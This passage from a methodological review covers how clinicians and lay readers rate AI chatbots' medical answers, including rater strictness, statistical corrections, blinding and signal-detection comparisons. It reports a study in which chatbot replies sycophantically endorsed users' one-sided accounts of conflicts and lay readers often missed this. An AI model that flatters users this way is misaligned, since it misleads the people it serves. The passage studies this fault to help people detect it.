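*ClinConsensus* has the largest comparison of physicians by experience. One group had 90 physicians, 80 of them residents (doctors still training in a specialty), and the other had 45, all more senior. Each group made 82,500 decisions about the same replies. The junior group marked 51.0% of the criteria as met and the senior group 54.3%, so they differed little in average strictness. On individual decisions, the groups' agreement averaged 0.772 on a scale called macro-F1, which here corresponds to matching roughly 77%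 of the time. Without the same figure for two physicians of equal rank, we can't tell whether seniority contributed to the mismatches. Among the three evaluators of drug-treatment answers described earlier, the expert found the most errors and the beginner the second most, so the number of errors found did not simply rise or fall with experience.

Region is the least studied of the three. In *Assessment of Physician Preferences for Large Language Model–Generated Responses* (Brooks, Blankson and colleagues, 2026), 52 physicians from several continents ranked replies by GPT-4, Meta AI and physicians on Reddit in spring 2025. Physicians in Europe slightly preferred Meta AI, and those in Africa, Asia and North America preferred GPT-4. Every regional and experience group ranked the human replies last. But each physician ranked replies to only three questions, and only nine of the 52 had more than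 15 years in practice, so the differences between groups could easily be due to chance. The study also measured preference rather than acceptability. Larger regional differences seem likely on questions where national guidelines conflict, such as how to take a baby's temperature.

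## How can ratings from different raters be compared fairly?

Some raters are stricter than others, meaning they generally give lower scores or flag more problems. Strictness explained only 2.4% of the variation in HealthBench's votes, but one strict rater can still make the worse system rank higher by judging more of the better system's answers than the other system's.

Suppose system A's answers deserve an average of 4.0 on a five-point scale and system B's deserve 3.6. Each system answers 100 questions, and two raters divide the answers between them. One rater scores accurately, and the other scores every answer one point too low.

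| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Deserved average | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| Strict rater's average | 3.0 (80 answers) | 2.6 (20 answers) |
| Other rater's average | 4.0 (20 answers) | 3.6 (80 answers) |
| Average of all scores | 3.2 | 3.4 |

System B comes out 0.2 points ahead, even though each rater scored A's answers 0.4 points higher than B's. The size of the error depends on how unevenly the strict rater's work falls on the two systems:

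apparent gap = true gap − extra strictness × (strict rater's share of A − strict rater's share of B) = 0.4 − 1 × (0.8 − 0.2) = −0.2

If the strict rater had judged half of each system's answers, the averages would be 3.5 and 3.1. Both would be too low, but the difference between them would be correct. Raters can easily end up judging a larger share of one system's answers than another's, for instance when a team adds a system late in a study, after some raters have left.

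Collecting more answers in the same proportions doesn't remove bias. Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026) point out in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* that extra data only narrow the confidence interval around a biased estimate. They were writing about AI graders, but the same arithmetic applies to clinicians.

### How much strictness varies

The best measurements of raters' strictness come from medical exams, where strict examiners have long been called "hawks" and lenient ones "doves". McManus, Thompson and Mollon (2006), in *Assessment of examiner leniency and stringency ('hawk-dove effect')*, studied the clinical exam for membership of the UK's Royal Colleges of Physicians. Two examiners watch the same candidate with the same patient and mark separately, so a consistent difference between their marks can only come from the examiners. The study covered 142,030 marks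 by 1,259 examiners. Of the variation due to candidates, tasks and examiners, 87% came from the candidates and 12% from examiners' strictness.

Correcting for strictness would have changed the result for about 4% of candidates. *Investigating possible ethnicity and sex bias in clinical examiners* attributes this small effect partly to the number of examiners, since ten assess each candidate. An AI answer usually has one to three raters, so a single strict clinician has far more influence on its score. Strictness can also vary more than it did in this exam. *Inter-rater reliability in clinical assessments* cites a test of communication skills in which differences in strictness accounted for 44% of the variation in scores, over four times as much as the students' ability did.

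A strict rater is not necessarily wrong. McManus and colleagues mention a proposal to call strict examiners "patient centred", because they put clinical standards ahead of the candidate's wish to pass. The methods below can put raters on a common scale, but they can't show which rater's idea of competent care is right.

### Who should rate which answers?

| Design | Can it compare systems? | Can it estimate strictness? |
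|---|---|---|
| Every rater judges every answer | Yes | Yes |
| Raters share some of the answers | Yes, with a correction if their shares of each system are uneven | Yes, if the shared answers link all the raters |
| One rater per question, judging every system's answer to it | Yes | Only if chance decides who gets which questions |
| One rater per answer, with no rule about systems | Not safely | Only if chance decides who gets which answers |

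When every rater judges every answer, which statisticians call a crossed design, each rater's strictness affects all the systems alike. In *Large Language Models as a New Tool for Therapists*, Lamm, Herbener and colleagues (2026) had 54 psychologists and doctors rate the same ten replies to fictitious patients in online therapy. Llama 3.1 70B had written five of the replies and psychologists the other five, and their average quality ratings in autumn 2025 were almost identical, at 4.00 and 3.96. The drawback of this design is the workload for raters, and Lamm and colleagues cut the number of replies from twenty to ten after a pilot test took too long. Their study is good evidence of what clinicians think of these ten replies, but much weaker evidence of how the model would reply to other patients.

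Small teams more often have a few raters and many answers. In *Comparative performance of nine large language models on professional Parkinson's disease tasks* (2026), two specialists rated every answer and a third settled their disagreements. This makes the comparison of the nine models fair, but any pass rate reflects the standards of those three people.

As a compromise, raters can share only some of the answers. In *Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Model Counseling for Continuous Glucose Monitoring in Diabetes* (Guo, Lai and colleagues, July 2026), three of the six clinicians rated each of 288 answers. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), six clinicians rotated so that one psychologist and two counsellors or therapists judged each of 90 conversations.

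Giving each question to a single rater who judges every system's answer, as Draelos and colleagues did with HealthAdvice, covers the most questions for a given budget. The comparison between systems is still fair, but the pass rates depend heavily on who the raters were. Suppose a rater of average strictness would accept 80% of A's answers and 70% of B's. Under the model in the next section, a rater one unit stricter would accept about 60% and 46%, and a rater one unit more lenient would accept about 92% and 86%. A is ahead in all three cases, but a hospital deciding whether A is good enough could see a pass rate of 60% or 92%, depending on which raters the researchers recruited.

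### A model with separate terms for quality and strictness

The many-facet Rasch model, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, estimates each rater's strictness along with the quality of the answers. In the notation used here, it is

log [ P(k) / P(k − 1) ] = q − d − s − τₖ

- P(k) is the probability that the rater gives the answer a score of k, and P(k − 1) the probability of the score just below.
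- q is the quality of the answer.
- d is the difficulty of the item, meaning how hard it is to score well on that part of the form. Completeness, for example, may be harder than clarity.
- s is the rater's strictness, as in the cumulative logit model described earlier.
- τₖ (tau) is the difficulty of the step from k − 1 to k.

Suppose q − d − τ₄ is 1 for an answer. A rater of average strictness (s = 0) choosing between a 3 and a 4 will give the 4 with odds of e¹, or about 2.7 to 1, which is a probability of 73%. The probability is 50% for a stricter rater (s = 1) and 88% for a more lenient one (s = −1).

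What d describes depends on what q describes. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) gives each text its own quality, q, so d describes the dimension that the raters are scoring. Katoch and colleagues assign q to a whole system, so d describes the question the system was asked. The first approach suits a team that wants to know which answers are good enough, and the second suits a team choosing a system.

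A mixed ordinal model does the same job. It adds terms for the answer and the item to the cumulative logit model, which already has one for strictness:

log [ P(Y ≤ k) / P(Y > k) ] = θₖ − q + d + s

It is "mixed" because it treats some of these terms, usually including strictness, as random draws from a larger population. This pulls extreme estimates towards the average, which is sensible for a rater who has judged only a few answers.

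Either kind of model would restore system A's lead in the opening example, because it compares the systems within each rater's own scores. When the design is balanced, the correction changes little. In the glucose-monitoring study, the AI's answers averaged 4.37 and the clinicians' 3.58, a gap of 0.79. Guo and colleagues' linear mixed model estimated the gap at 0.78.

These models normally assume that a rater is equally strict from start to finish, but *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) warns that strictness can drift. In *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues (2026) had three surgeons score answers about mouth cancer in two rounds. The average for one chatbot, built on GPT-5, rose from 3.80 to 4.78, although the researchers had removed only citations and similar references from the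 text. The surgeons' scores had risen together, so their high ICC in the second round (0.965) did not reveal the change. In the study of suicide risk, the researchers checked agreement after every 30 conversations, but such a check would miss a shift that all the raters share. Mixing in a few answers that the raters have already scored would detect it.

### Why raters need shared answers

Suppose three clinicians in Boston rate 50 answers and give an average score of 3.2, while three in Leeds rate 50 other answers and give an average of 3.8. The Boston clinicians may be stricter, or the answers they rated may be worse. We can't tell which from the equation, because adding the same amount to q for every Boston answer and to s for every Boston rater leaves q − s, and therefore every predicted score, unchanged.

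McManus and colleagues had to compare examiners who worked at different centres and never met. A single examiner can link the two groups by travelling to the other centre and marking alongside a colleague there. Similarly, raters A and D can be compared without rating any of the same answers, as long as A shares some with B, B with C, and C with D.

A single answer scored by both raters is mathematically enough to compare their strictness, but far too little in practice. If each score has a random error of about 0.7 points, the estimated difference in strictness has a standard error of about 1 point with one shared answer and about 0.2 points with 20.

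Software may produce estimates even without any links. A mixed model, for instance, can do so by assuming that the Boston and Leeds clinicians come from the same population and are equally strict on average. That is reasonable if the answers were assigned to the cities at random, since the two sets of answers should then be of similar quality. Otherwise, the estimates rely on this assumption in place of data.

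### What z-scores remove

A simpler correction is to express each score relative to the rater's other scores. Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2025) did this for MedHELM, a collection of 35 tests of medical language models. Twenty clinicians each rated some of the answers from two of the tests for accuracy, completeness and clarity, with at least two clinicians per answer. The researchers averaged the three ratings and then calculated

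z = (x − m) / sd

where x is a rater's score for one answer, m is the average of that rater's scores, and sd is their standard deviation.

Suppose a lenient rater gives three answers a 3, a 4 and a 5, while a strict rater gives the same answers a 2, a 3 and a 4. Converting each rater's scores to z-scores gives −1, 0 and 1 in both cases, which removes the difference in strictness. But a rater who gives three dangerous answers a 1, a 2 and a 3 also ends up with −1, 0 and 1. If the pass mark is 3, the lenient rater's 3 and this rater's 3 both pass, but their z-scores are −1 and 1. No cut-off on the z-scores can reproduce the pass mark, because a z-score measures only how an answer compares with the others that the same rater scored.

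Bedi and colleagues reasonably used z-scores to measure how far raters agreed on which answers were better, but researchers need the original scores to report how many answers are acceptable.

Z-scores also remove real differences between systems when raters see different mixtures of them. In the opening example, subtracting each rater's own average makes system A score higher again, but by 0.26 points instead of 0.4. Strictness lowers the strict rater's average, but judging mostly answers from the better system raises it, so subtracting that average also removes some of A's real advantage. If one rater had judged only A and the other only B, the gap would disappear.

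### Is a parent's 4 the same as a pediatrician's 4?

To compare clinicians with lay readers fairly, researchers have to correct for differences in strictness and have both groups judge the same answers. Otherwise, a gap in ratings may only mean that one group had harder material. Both groups also have to be asked the same questions about those answers, because the same person might respond differently to "Is this advice safe?" and "Would you feel safe following it?"

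The points on the scale must also mean the same thing to both groups, which is the hardest condition to check. A pediatrician may give the fever answer a 2 for safety because of the missing warning, while a parent gives it a 4 because nothing in it sounds dangerous. The parent may be more lenient, or may take "safe" to mean "free of alarming advice".

*Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) shows how to test for such differences. The study compared nine language models with human raters who scored social media comments for hatefulness on a ten-item form. The same tests would work for clinicians and lay readers.

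One test is to estimate the steps τₖ separately for each group. On a scale that works, each step is harder than the one before. If the step from 3 to 4 is harder than the step from 4 to 5, the raters are not treating 4 as a distinct level. If the steps are in order but spaced differently in the two groups, a 4 covers a different range of quality in each group.

Researchers can also add a term to the model for how much harder or easier an item is for one group than for the other. Suppose parents are exactly as strict as clinicians about clarity but one unit more lenient about safety. A model with a single strictness term for each rater would make the parents look about half a unit more lenient on both, which is wrong for both items. With the extra term, researchers can see that the groups are comparable on clarity and report safety separately.

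Researchers can also estimate answer quality and item difficulty from the clinicians' ratings, hold those values fixed, and fit the lay readers' ratings to the resulting scale. If the lay ratings fit badly, the two groups are probably using the rating scale differently.

High agreement between raters does not make these tests unnecessary. The language models in Sachdeva and Boudol's study agreed well with each other about violent content (alpha 0.758), yet the steps on that item were out of order. A scale built on the models' ratings ranked the comments much as the human scale did (correlation 0.916), but it placed the most severe items much further apart.

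None of these tests can detect a difference that affects every item equally. If parents score every item one unit more leniently, the difference will appear in the model as leniency, even if it arose because they understood the whole scale differently. The only remedy is to ask some parents why they chose their scores.

### When raters can tell who wrote the answer

Blinding can fail almost completely. Vollmer and colleagues tested whether access to the German guideline on mouth cancer improved a model's answers. They deleted the citations from every answer and asked the surgeons to guess which answers came from a model with access. The surgeons were right in 98.5% of 1,498 guesses. The three evaluators in *Human vs. artificial intelligence* could also reliably pick out ChatGPT's answers, which the paper calls "de facto unblinding".

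Lamm and colleagues' clinicians did less well, correctly identifying 79% of the psychologists' replies and 63% of the AI's. The two sets were of similar length, which may have made them harder to tell apart.

Surgeons who correctly guessed which answers had used the guideline may still have rated them fairly. Vollmer and colleagues suggest that the surgeons may have recognised these answers partly because they were more complete, in which case the higher scores were at least partly deserved. The ratings alone can't separate the effect of bias from that of completeness, so the researchers based their main conclusions on retrieval records and an AI grader blinded to which answers had used the guideline.

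Editing the answers can remove some clues to who wrote them. For *Validation of the safety, empathy and utility of a large language model*, researchers cut one to three sentences from the beginning and end of each chatbot reply, where the chatbot used stock phrases of sympathy and encouragement. This also brought the replies closer in length to the human ones. But the evaluator then judged a text that no parent would receive, and in other settings such a cut may remove the advice on when to call a doctor. It is better to give all the writers the same length limit beforehand. Length matters even when raters don't guess the source, since *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that the clinical answers that won comparisons were longer but not safer.

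The order of the answers can also affect the scores, because a mediocre answer looks better after a poor one and raters get tired. In *Evaluating search-enabled large language model interfaces for mpox public health consultation*, five raters scored six chatbots' answers to each question, but the researchers did not formally randomise the order within each question. If one chatbot usually came first, any advantage of being first would look like better quality, and adding raters who saw the same order would not correct this. Researchers can solve this problem by putting each system in each position equally often.

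### How many ratings count as evidence?

Three clinicians who each rate the same 100 answers produce 300 ratings, but these contain less information than ratings of 300 different answers. The effective number is roughly

n / [1 + (m − 1) × r]

where n is the number of ratings, m is the number of ratings per answer and r is the reliability of one rater's score. With r = 0.6, the 300 ratings are worth about 300 / 2.2 = 136 independent ones. An analysis that treats them as 300 will give confidence intervals that are about a third too narrow, and will find "significant" differences too often.

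Guo and colleagues allowed for similarities between ratings from the same clinician and between ratings of the same case. Each answer was rated three times, but their main model had no term for the individual answer. The published interval for the AI's lead, 0.69 to 0.87 points, is therefore probably somewhat too narrow, though a wider one would still be far from zero. Lamm and colleagues averaged each clinician's scores before comparing the two sources. This accounts for repeated ratings by the same clinician, but not for the use of only five patient messages.

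Testing many outcomes causes a similar excess of false findings. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* has 11 rated domains. If two systems were equally good and the domains were independent, 11 tests at the usual 0.05 threshold would produce at least one false difference 43% of the time. Halo effects make ratings in different domains correlate, so the true figure would be lower. The gap between clinicians and models was too large to be explained by multiple testing. Clinicians had an 11% chance of a high rating for avoiding critical omissions, while every model had a chance above 90%. With smaller gaps, researchers should name one main outcome before they see the data and adjust the p-values for the rest.

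### What the CHART statement asks for

The main reporting standard for these studies is the Chatbot Assessment Reporting Tool, or CHART, which six journals published simultaneously in 2025, according to the EQUATOR Network, a register of reporting guidelines. Huo, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Reporting guideline for Chatbot Health Advice studies*, developed its 12 items with the help of 531 clinicians, researchers, editors, patients and others. CHART asks researchers to state:

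- the exact model and version, the dates of the queries, the prompts and all the answers
- the reference standard that defines a successful answer
- how many people evaluated the answers, who they were, and whether they knew which chatbot wrote them
- how the researchers chose the sample size and analysed the data
- what they found when they looked for harmful, biased or misleading answers

The CHART checklist has no item on how the researchers divided the answers among the raters, the order in which raters saw them, differences in strictness between raters, or whether blinding worked. A study could therefore follow every item and still publish the reversed ranking from the opening example, without giving readers enough information to spot it. Huo and colleagues describe CHART as a guide to reporting, not a tool for judging a study's quality, so it would be unfair to expect it to prevent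 such errors. But studies could include a short table showing how many of each system's answers each rater judged.

### A design that a small team could run

Suppose a team has two systems, six clinicians and 60 questions from patients, which makes 120 answers. All six clinicians judge both answers to 15 of the questions. The team randomly assigns the other 45 questions to pairs of clinicians, three to each of the 15 possible pairs. Every clinician then judges 60 answers, half of them from each system, and judges some of the same answers as every other clinician. At about four minutes per answer, the time that whole-answer ratings took in CQA-Eval, each clinician would work for four hours, compared with eight if everyone judged all 120 answers.

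The clinicians should come from more than one hospital and should first practise on a few answers that are not part of the study. The fever answer could be one of these, to check whether they look for omissions. The form needs only a yes/no verdict on whether the answer meets the standard of care (the main outcome) and a label for any issue that could cause severe harm. Both systems get the same length limit. Each clinician sees the answers in a different random order, with the two answers to a question well apart, and guesses the source of each answer only after all the ratings are finished. A few weeks later, the clinicians judge five of the answers again, to show how consistent they are and whether they have become stricter or more lenient.

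To compare systems, the team can fit a mixed model to the yes/no verdicts, with terms for the system, question, answer and rater. It should publish each clinician's pass rate on the 15 shared questions alongside the overall pass rate. If the clinicians' rates range from 60% to 90%, readers will know that the overall figure depends heavily on which clinicians were on the panel.

With 60 questions, a pass rate of 80% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, even before allowing for differences between raters. The study could detect a large gap between the systems but would probably miss a small one. It also can't show that a system is safe, because even if none of a system's 60 answers has a severe problem, the true rate of severe problems could still be as high as 5%.

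## Do clinicians flag more problems than lay readers, and why?

In most comparisons, clinicians judge AI answers more harshly than patients and other lay readers do. But researchers have usually asked the two groups different questions, and in a few studies the groups agreed or the lay readers were harsher.

### Where clinicians were more critical

*What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) examines a fault that lay readers may mistake for kindness. Someone who complains to a chatbot about a colleague may get a comforting reply that also agrees the colleague is to blame, although the chatbot has only the user's account. The paper calls this kind of agreement "Endorse", which includes accepting the user's explanation of events, accepting the user's moral judgement of other people, and intensifying the emotion. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 wrote the replies to Reddit posts, some in its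 default style and others in the role of a friend or a therapist.

Two clinically trained raters from a university's counselling program marked each behaviour as present or absent in 60 replies. Ninety-four American adults, about three per reply, did the same with a version of the form adapted for lay readers. Both trained raters marked an endorsing behaviour as present in 30 instances, and the lay majority also marked it in 18 of them (60%). When both trained raters marked a behaviour as absent, the lay majority agreed 86% of the time. The friend's replies endorsed the user's view more than the therapist's did, yet lay readers rated the two about equally helpful (2.87 and 2.78 on a scale from 0 to 4).

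The trained raters are not a very reliable reference, since their agreement coefficient for Endorse was only 0.40. The comparison also leaves out the instances on which they disagreed. Those were probably harder, so lay readers might have done worse on the full set.

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) compared how five physicians and ten lay readers rated the same 90 answers that GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave to 30 questions from a Reddit medical forum. The physicians scored accuracy, completeness, urgency, logical consistency and potential harm. The lay readers scored whether the advice was actionable, easy to understand and trustworthy. Physicians clearly preferred GPT-5, giving it 4.03 for accuracy against 3.65 for Claude and 3.49 for Gemini. Lay readers trusted GPT-5 and Claude almost equally, scoring them 3.98 and 3.91.

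Lay readers could tell the models apart when asked about something they could observe. For actionability, they gave GPT-5 4.36 and Gemini 3.65, a wider gap than in the physicians' accuracy ratings, and ranked the three models in the same order as the physicians did. For ease of understanding, the order was reversed, with Gemini first at 4.20 and GPT-5 last at 3.83. Afolabi and colleagues conclude that lay ratings hardly separated the models, which is true for trust but not for these two measures.

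The largest lay sample comes from Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, who recruited 300 people for three experiments. The answers came from GPT-3, a model that predates ChatGPT, and from doctors on the website HealthTap. Four physicians judged whether each AI answer was accurate (yes, maybe or no), and the researchers sorted the answers into high and low accuracy. In the second experiment, 96 lay readers rated answers without knowing who had written them. The preprint, *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), gives these results:

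| | Doctors' answers | High-accuracy AI | Low-accuracy AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers who called the answer valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthiness (1 to 5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Would follow the advice (1 to 5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| Understood the answer (1 to 5) | 3.97 | 4.58 | 4.48 |

Lay readers were about as willing to follow the low-accuracy answers as the doctors' answers. However, an answer could be labelled "low accuracy" even if one of the four physicians rated it "yes" and the other three "maybe". The physicians also seem to have known that an AI had written the answers, which may have made them harsher. Some of the answers that lay readers supposedly should have rejected may therefore have been acceptable.

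In *Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Clinical Summaries Through a Dual-Perspective Framework*, Han and colleagues (2026) asked 10 parents and 8 pediatric cardiologists to rate 50 summaries that GPT-4o mini wrote from intensive-care notes in July 2025. Two parents and two cardiologists rated each summary. On a four-point scale, the parents' average scores on three helpfulness questions ranged from 3.25 to 3.36, while the cardiologists averaged 2.97 on how helpful the summary would be to a family (p = 0.007). The difference is modest, and the questions were similar but not identical. The paper also reports that cardiologists judged accuracy less favourably than parents did, but only the cardiologists rated accuracy.

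### Where the groups agreed

In the study of connective tissue diseases described earlier, patients and rheumatologists both favoured Gemini. The twenty patients, five for each disease, ranked its answer first of the four 59% of the time, and the rheumatologists did so 63% of the time. Patients put Google's search summary last 55% of the time and rheumatologists 57%. Both last-place figures include 10 percentage points from eight questions that Google did not answer, for which Kremer and colleagues automatically ranked it last, but the two groups still agree without those points. These patients had the disease they were reading about, and 85% of them scored high on a test of how well people use online health information, so they may have been unusually good judges.

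*Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* asked 150 members of the public and 23 licensed therapists the same five questions about answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, Llama and human therapists. The survey, run from November 2024 to January 2025, did not mention AI until participants had finished rating. Both groups rated the models' answers higher than the human therapists' answers for clarity, support, respect and how well they answered the question, and also higher overall. The therapists also rated the models' answers more acceptable from a professional perspective, which is close to a judgement of clinical acceptability.

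These two studies are good evidence that clinicians and lay readers like similar answers, but much weaker evidence that lay readers can spot dangerous ones, because few of the answers were dangerous. The rheumatologists rated almost everything as medically correct, and the researchers in the mental health study had checked the answers for harmful content beforehand. The human therapists' answers were posts on a public message board, which may have set a low standard.

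### Has anyone given both groups the same list?

No published study seems to have had clinicians and lay readers check the same AI answers against the same list of clinical issues and counted what each group marked. Researchers tend to ask the two groups different questions, as Med-PaLM's developers did with their separate forms. A review, *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, found that patients often appreciated the extra detail in AI answers, while several studies had clinicians check whether the answers were correct and safe. People asked whether an answer is useful will report fewer dangers than people asked to look for them.

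In the study that comes closest to having clinicians and lay readers list problems on the same form, lay readers reported problems more often, but the form covered only bias. Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues (2024), in *A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases*, had physicians, health equity experts and ordinary consumers check answers from Google's Med-PaLM 2 for six kinds of bias, such as stereotypes or inaccuracy for some groups. All three groups used the same form on answers to the same 240 questions, 100 of which came from a set designed to provoke biased answers. By majority vote, the consumers reported bias more often than either the physicians or the health equity experts.

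Pfohl and colleagues suggest that consumers may have drawn on a broader range of experience, or may have reported bias out of caution when a question required expertise they lacked. The study had no reference standard for checking which judgments were right, but physicians did miss some real problems. When Med-PaLM 2 repeated a false belief about differences in skin thickness between Black and white patients, only one of five physicians and one of five equity experts flagged it.

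In *Error Detection and Correction in Chinese Radiology Reports Using Large Language Models*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) had eight people with different training search the same 200 reports for errors. Radiologists, rather than a language model, had written the reports, and half contained errors that a senior radiologist had confirmed. Radiologists found about 80% of the errors and non-physicians found 38%. The non-physicians also raised far more false alarms, so clinicians simply marking more things can't explain the gap.

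### Detecting a fault and being ready to flag it

Two people can flag different numbers of problems because one is better at telling good answers from bad, or because one needs less evidence to flag one. Signal detection theory distinguishes these two explanations. In this theory, every answer gives the rater some level of suspicion, which is higher on average for faulty answers, and the rater flags an answer when the suspicion passes a threshold.

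The calculation needs two figures. The hit rate H is the share of faulty answers that the rater flags, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of good answers that the rater flags. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on a normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The first result, d′ ("d-prime"), measures how well a rater detects problems. It is 0 for someone who guesses and above 3 for someone who is nearly always right. The second, c, is the criterion, which is positive for a rater who is reluctant to flag and negative for one who flags readily.

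For Endorse, the lay majority had a hit rate of 60%, and its specificity of 86% means a false-alarm rate of 14%. So

d′ = 0.253 − (−1.080) = 1.33

c = −½ × (0.253 − 1.080) = 0.41

The lay majority had some ability to detect endorsement and was fairly reluctant to report it. Chi and colleagues also give figures for two other kinds of behaviour, "Soothe" (comforting the user) and "Reframe" (offering another way to see the situation), which allow the same calculation:

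| Behaviour | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endorse | 60% | 14% | 1.33 | 0.41 |
| Reframe | 67% | 20% | 1.28 | 0.20 |
| Soothe | 86% | 41% | 1.31 | −0.43 |

The d′ values are almost the same for all three behaviours, so by this measure lay readers caught fewer endorsements mainly because they were less ready to say that they had seen one. Their reluctance may be sensible, since endorsement was the rarest of the three and comfort was in nearly every reply. Chi and colleagues instead describe endorsement as a blind spot that lay readers have particular difficulty identifying.

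This reading is tentative. With only 30 confirmed instances, the true hit rate for Endorse could be from 42% to 75%, which would put d′ between about 0.9 and 1.8. Individual lay readers also agreed with each other much less about Endorse (intraclass correlation 0.08) than about the other two (0.27 and 0.29), so it may really have been harder to judge.

A majority vote also makes lay readers look more accurate than a patient reading alone. If three people vote independently and their majority has a 60% hit rate and a 14% false-alarm rate, each person has a hit rate of about 57%, a false-alarm rate of about 24%, and a d′ of only 0.9.

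Suppose that 20 of 100 answers have a real fault and that the lay readers have the rates above. The clinicians are hypothetical, with a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, which gives a d′ of 2.56 and a c of 0.

| | Lay readers | Invented clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty answers flagged, of 20 | 12 | 18 |
| Good answers flagged, of 80 | 11 | 8 |
| Total flagged | 23 | 26 |
| Faulty answers missed | 8 | 2 |

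The two groups flagged almost the same number of answers, but lay readers missed four times as many faults as clinicians, and nearly half of the answers they flagged were fine. The totals alone would not show this difference. Lay readers can't close the gap by flagging more answers, because with a d′ of 1.33, they would have to flag about 38 of the 80 good answers to catch 18 of the 20 faults.

### Knowing what is false and noticing what is missing

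The simplest explanation for the gap is that a reader needs medical knowledge to recognise a false medical claim. The radiology study supports this because the readers' results followed their training. Each row below averages two people:

| Readers | All errors found | Omissions found | Error-free reports flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior radiologists | 78% | 75% | 0% | Cannot be calculated |
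| Junior radiologists | 80% | 72% | 1% | 3.2 |
| Other doctors | 66% | 59% | 13% | 1.5 |
| Non-physicians | 38% | 20% | 17% | 0.6 |

The d′ values are rough because Zhou and colleagues count hits per error and false alarms per report, but the differences between groups are large. The criterion was about 0.7 for the junior radiologists and 0.6 for the non-physicians, so the two groups were similarly reluctant to flag errors and differed almost entirely in their ability to detect them. The other doctors' detection fell between that of these two groups, which suggests that the relevant knowledge is fairly specific and that general medical training provides only part of it.

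The same study suggests that lay readers find missing information especially hard to notice. Radiologists found omissions almost as often as other errors, while non-physicians found only one in five omissions. That figure is imprecise, because one of the two non-physicians found 31% and the other 6%, but both did worse on omissions than on errors overall. A radiologist knows what a chest scan report normally contains and can notice when part of it is missing, just as a pediatrician would expect the emergency warning in the fever answer and most parents would not.

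Knowledge doesn't guarantee detection, though, as the medical experts who missed most of the errors in MDHJudgments showed.

### When good writing passes for accuracy

Lay readers may also use qualities they can assess, such as clear wording, to judge medical content they can't check. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes an experiment published in August 2026. Nearly 800 people, from the general public to primary care physicians, diagnosed skin conditions with help from an AI that could explain its suggestions in fluent language. These explanations improved lay people's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and reduced it by about 21% when the AI was wrong.

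A fluent explanation seems to have made lay people more willing to accept the AI's answer without making them much better at telling whether it was right. Physicians' accuracy did not fall when the AI was wrong, and medical students were more easily misled than experienced doctors. But physicians also tended to defer to the AI if they saw its suggestion before forming their own opinion. This matters for rating studies because raters normally read the AI's answer first. Asking clinicians to write down the essential points of a good answer before they see the AI's would be a simple precaution.

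The results from Shekar and colleagues also fit this explanation. Lay readers called 19% of the doctors' answers invalid but only 13% of the low-accuracy AI answers. The doctors' answers were often hurried and full of typing errors, and readers found them harder to understand. If we treat "not valid" as a flag and the physicians' labels as correct, lay readers had a hit rate of 13% and a false-alarm rate of 5% on the AI answers. That gives a d′ of about 0.5 and a c of about 1.4, so these readers were poor at detecting inaccurate answers and rarely flagged any answer. The physicians' labels are too loose for precise figures, and the AI answers came from a model that is now outdated.

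A reader who judges by general impression should give similar scores for every quality. In *Evaluating large language models in pediatric fever management*, doctors scored each chatbot higher for accuracy than for other qualities, while scores from relatives of pediatric patients did not differ significantly between qualities. This suggests that the relatives may have relied more on general impression, but the two groups filled in different questionnaires, and differences can also fail to reach significance when there are too few ratings.

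Good writing sways clinicians too, as the earlier evidence on halo effects shows. The therapists who preferred the chatbots' answers may have been responding to the same polish that pleased other readers. Fluency therefore explains the gap between clinicians and lay readers better when clinicians can check a diagnosis or a dose against their own knowledge than when the main question is whether a reply is kind and clear.

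### Are clinicians less tolerant of risk?

A clinician who has seen a baby die of meningitis may flag a missing warning that a parent considers a minor gap, even if both noticed it. This explanation is plausible, but hardly any of the evidence tests it. To measure clinicians' threshold for flagging a problem, researchers need a reference that doesn't come from those clinicians. Most of these studies used the clinicians' verdicts as the reference, so the clinicians' false-alarm rate is unknown.

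Where there was an independent reference, the radiologists flagged almost no error-free reports, whereas people with a low threshold for flagging would be expected to flag many. But the radiologists were looking for mistakes in a text, and few of them would hesitate over whether "left" should have been "right". Personal caution can affect a clinician's judgment far more when the question is whether advice is too risky for a patient.

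The mental health study indirectly supports this. Its therapists judged the models' answers professionally acceptable, yet only about a quarter would recommend a language model to patients even for general information. For advice like that given in a therapy session, 4% were somewhat likely to recommend one and 70% were extremely unlikely to. They often mentioned the risk of incorrect or harmful content. They seem to have tolerated less risk when they imagined sending a patient to the chatbot than when they rated a single reply. But about three quarters of the lay participants also preferred a human therapist, so this caution wasn't limited to clinicians.

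Clinicians also differ a great deal among themselves. In *IndoNutriQA* (2026), a dietitian and two nutritionists scored the same 50 answers to Indonesian nutrition questions on a five-point scale. All three had a reference answer and the patient's diagnosis, and they didn't know which system had written each answer. Their average safety scores were 2.94, 3.88 and 4.66. That 1.72-point range is far larger than the difference of 0.3 to 0.4 points between parents and cardiologists on the four-point helpfulness scale. When a panel has only a few clinicians, an apparent difference between clinicians and lay readers may come mostly from which clinicians took part.

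### When the answer carries an AI label

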